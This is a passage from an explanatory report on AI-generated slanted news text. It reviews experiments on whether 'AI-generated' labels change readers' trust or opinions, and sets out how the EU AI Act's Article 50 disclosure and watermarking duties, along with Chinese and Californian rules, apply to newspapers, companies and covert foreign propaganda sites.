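The method requires the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model. A provider such as OpenAI has both for its customers' models, and so does a company that downloads a fine-tuned version of a public model. A reader who has only an article can't use the method, nor can a researcher who can talk to a chatbot but not download it. The method also can't detect slant that comes from a prompt, and CopyCop's operators mainly used prompts to slant their text.

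## Do labels and disclosure laws protect readers?

Labeling a text as AI-written can make readers trust it less, but in two large experiments the labels did not clearly change how much readers supported the policy they had read about. The European Union now requires such labels on some published text, though not on articles that an editor has properly checked. These rules apply equally to slanted and balanced articles because they concern a text's origin.

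### Labels and persuasion

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each policy, and the researchers edited the messages only to correct factual errors. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written their message, some were told that a policy expert had, and the rest were given no author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100 after participants read the messages.

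| Comparison | Difference in the shift | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to +0.80 |

Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not overlooked the label. Even at the low end of the first interval, the label would remove only 1.73 points, or about 18 percent of the average shift. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

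The design favoured the messages in some ways. The researchers picked policies on which few people have firm views, and the word "expert" may have given the AI some authority. Among people who saw no label, 31 percent guessed that a machine had written the message. Every group read a message, so part of the 9.74 points may come from asking people the same question twice. That would affect every group alike and leave the comparison between labels intact. Older participants responded about 3 points less well to the AI label than to the human one.

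### Less trust, same opinion

A British experiment found that a label reduces trust. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The page looked like BBC News. About half of the participants saw a notice at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the report, next to an "AI" icon.

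| Outcome | Scale | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | 5 points | −0.16 (significant) |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | 4 points | −0.10 (significant) |
| Support for the policy | 5 points | −0.02 |
| Concern about misinformation online | 5 points | −0.01 |

The sample is better than most in this field because the researchers drew it at random from British addresses, while Gallegos and colleagues recruited people who had signed up to a survey site. The effects are small, though. Perceived accuracy fell by about 4 percent of the scale.

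The label's negative effect may also be shrinking. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and for them the label's effect works out to a loss of roughly 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. When the survey ran in mid-2024, about half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

Other studies have found larger effects from AI labels, but many of them measured how persuasive people judged a text to be rather than how much it changed their views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. People can rate an argument as weak and still move toward its conclusion, as the GPT-3 propaganda experiment suggested.

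### Labels that address the slant

An "AI-generated" label does not show which facts a text leaves out. Reading the economic report lowered the Millbrook resident's opinion of the speed cameras from +0.5 to −1.0. If a label removed 18 percent of that shift, the most that the interval in the American experiment allows, the opinion would still be −0.73. A note about the 11 deaths, placed beside the report, could in principle restore the original weights and bring the opinion back to +0.5. Real frames seldom cancel out completely, but a note half as effective would bring the opinion to −0.25, still a much larger correction than the label's.

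The British experiment comes fairly close to testing a label on slanted text. Half the participants read an article that gave only the benefits of a basic income, and half read one that also gave the costs. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about the same amount for both articles, so it did not help readers tell the one-sided article from the balanced one.

Wang and colleagues found that the label reduced the loss of interest caused by one-sided framing, and they suggest that labels may help people judge such text more objectively. This interpretation is doubtful because the comparison was unplanned, the result was barely statistically significant, and people can be interested in a policy without judging it objectively.

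Labels can also warn of a post's possible harm instead of disclosing its origin. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label about AI origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Labels about harm, or about both, were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. But somebody has to decide which posts are harmful, and a true article that omits the deaths in Millbrook might not count as harmful.

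Telling people about the bias made no clear difference in the writing-assistant and e-book experiments. But those notices did not include the missing side of the argument, which the note about the deaths would provide.

### Side effects on true and unlabelled text

Labeling a text's origin can make readers doubt it even when it is accurate. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment on news headlines by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi. People rated a headline as less accurate and were less willing to share it when it was labeled "AI-generated", even if it was true or a person had written it. Altay and Gilardi think readers took the label to mean that a machine had done all the work without supervision.

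If so, a more precise label should help, but the results are mixed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reviews a study in which readers trusted articles with an AI label less, although they rated them as accurate and fair. A list of the article's sources softened the effect. *Unspectacular Feed* describes another study, in which detailed notices about AI use and human oversight led more people to check sources but reduced their trust and their subscriptions, even though the participants had preferred the detailed version. A newspaper that fully discloses its methods may therefore lose readers to one that doesn't.

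Labelling some text may make readers more inclined to believe text without a label. *Unspectacular Feed* also describes an experiment on claims with pictures, in which labels on generated images reduced belief in the false claims that those images illustrated. But the labels also made participants more inclined to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled ones. The effect may be stronger or weaker for text, where readers have no picture to inspect.

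When some machine-written articles are labelled, readers have some reason to infer that unlabelled ones are human. Suppose that out of 1,000 articles, people wrote 700, honest outlets generated 200 and covert sites generated 100. Without labels, 30 percent of the articles a reader can't tell apart are machine-written. Once the honest outlets label theirs, only 100 of the 800 unlabelled articles are, or 12.5 percent. A reader who assumes unlabelled text is human will be right more often, but every article they wrongly take for human writing will come from a covert site.

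### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains the rules on disclosure. They distinguish a provider, which develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses one professionally. *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) sets out how the European Commission, the EU's executive, reads these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. In a cover note dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) wrote that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every language version.

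Providers must mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate in a form that software can read, and must give people a way to check for the mark. This duty clearly covers reframing, since the guidelines require a mark for rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning, though not for spelling corrections or translations. It also covers text that mixes human and machine writing.

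A machine-readable mark informs only readers who check for it. The European Commission treats the moment when someone decides to check a text as that person's first exposure to the information. The marks also need to work only as well as current technology allows for the type of content, and a single reframed sentence is usually too short for a detectable watermark.

The duty under Article 50 applies only to complete AI systems, including those released under an open-source licence. So it does not require a developer who publishes only a model's weights to build in a watermark, though the Commission encourages it.

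Deployers have a separate duty to tell readers when a machine generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public about a matter of public interest. Readers must be able to see the notice without a special tool, and the guidelines place it at the start of the text. (The British experiment put its notice at the end, so a notice at the start might work differently.) One of the Commission's examples is close to a Millbrook story, a generated summary on a newspaper's website of an article about a town council's decision.

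This second duty has a large exemption. A deployer needs no notice if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and someone is legally responsible for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including at least the facts. A grammar check or a quick approval is not enough. The outlet should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

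The exemption protects accurate, edited journalism from the loss of trust that a label causes, and readers still have someone to hold accountable. Its weakness is that the guidelines require only an accuracy check, which all three Millbrook reports would pass.

### Dates and the code of practice

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of older systems four extra months to add their marks but did not delay the duty to notify readers.

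| Requirement | Date |
|---|---|
| Visible notice on published text | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems new to the market from that date | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| Shared way of checking marks, for companies that signed the code of practice | 2 February 2027 |

Text that an outlet published before 2 August needs no notice, but text that it generated earlier and published later does.

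The last date comes from a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code adds no duties to those in the Act. One part covers marking by providers, and the other covers notices by deployers, who can use a common EU icon. The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part on marking, and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites signed the part on notices.

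According to the IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, signatories mark content with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and offer the public a free way to check for them. They can also keep a log of what their systems produce. The law firm PLMJ notes that logs suit text better than fingerprints do, but that neither is enough alone. The IPTC points out that no current technique is as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as the law requires, so signatories are promising to work toward that standard.

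The recitals of the Digital Omnibus state that signing a code like this one does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law, so a regulator could still find that a signatory's watermark falls short. The Commission nevertheless promotes signing as a route to legal certainty, and companies that don't sign will have to show that their own methods are adequate.

### China and California

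China's labelling measures, which four government agencies issued in March 2025 and which took effect that September, cover text. Services that generate text have to add a visible notice in many cases and put a hidden record of its origin in the file's metadata. Unlike Article 50, the measures also require online platforms to look for the hidden record and label posts that contain it. If the record is missing but a platform finds other signs of AI generation, it labels the post as suspected AI content. This can catch text whose author removed the notice, but it relies on detection that works worst on short or mixed passages.

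California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires the makers of large generative systems to offer a detection tool and put hidden disclosures in their systems' output. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so it does not apply to a reframed news article, however large the system that wrote it.

### Three cases under EU law

The table applies Article 50 to a newspaper that uses a commercial model to reframe its own story, a company that tunes a model on its marketing copy, and a covert foreign site with readers in the EU.

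| Case | Who must mark the text for software | Notice to readers | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, with an editor's check | The system's provider | Not needed if the check is thorough | National authority for the newspaper, usually the EU's AI Office for a large AI company's own system |
| Company with a tuned model | The company itself | Not for ordinary advertising | National authority |
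| Covert foreign site | The site's operators, if they run their own altered system | Required | National authority, if it can reach them |

In the first case, a careful editor would find every figure in the economic report correct and could publish it without a notice. If a model reworded the story after the editor approved it, that exemption from the notice would no longer apply. Copying and editing may also remove the provider's mark. The editor knows that a machine changed the frame, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues asked for in 2021, but the reader doesn't know.

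If a company modifies an existing system, for instance by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name, the European Commission considers that company the provider of a new system. This gives the company more duties than it may expect. It can rely on the original developer's watermark but has to show that the watermark still works after the fine-tuning, which is not certain.

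Advertisements and product descriptions need a notice to readers only if they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Copy for the dietary supplements in Graham and colleagues' experiment could therefore need one, unless a qualified person had reviewed it and somebody took responsibility for it. If the company turned its model into a shopping chatbot, customers would have to know that they were talking to a machine. Article 50 would not require it to reveal that it had trained the chatbot to favour its own products, though consumer law might. Autocomplete tools, which shifted opinions in the writing experiments, do not have to be identified as AI, because the Commission does not count them as interacting directly with people.

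A company in breach can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The maximum is therefore €60 million for a group with a turnover of €2 billion, and €300,000 for a small firm with a turnover of €10 million.

Operators of covert sites have the clearest duty to disclose AI-written text, but the least reason to comply. The rules apply to operators outside the EU who foresee that people inside it will read their text, and the guidelines give a website that posts unreviewed AI articles on EU policy as an example of one that can't use the editorial exemption. An operator couldn't qualify by inventing an editor, because a real person or organisation has to hold legal responsibility. Operators who alter an open-weight model and run it themselves, as CopyCop's probably did,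 also seem to count as providers, who must mark their text in a machine-readable way.

Anyone can complain to a national authority about such a site, but the authority would have to identify the operators and collect a fine from people who may be in Russia, for example. Social media companies that only pass the articles on are not deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and notices but cannot require it under Article 50. The largest platforms do have a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess and reduce the risks from disinformation.

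One advantage of Article 50 is that investigators don't have to prove an article is false or slanted. They only have to prove that a machine generated or altered it and that the site published it without a notice or a proper review. Instructions to a model left in the text, like those on DC Weekly, would be strong evidence of that.
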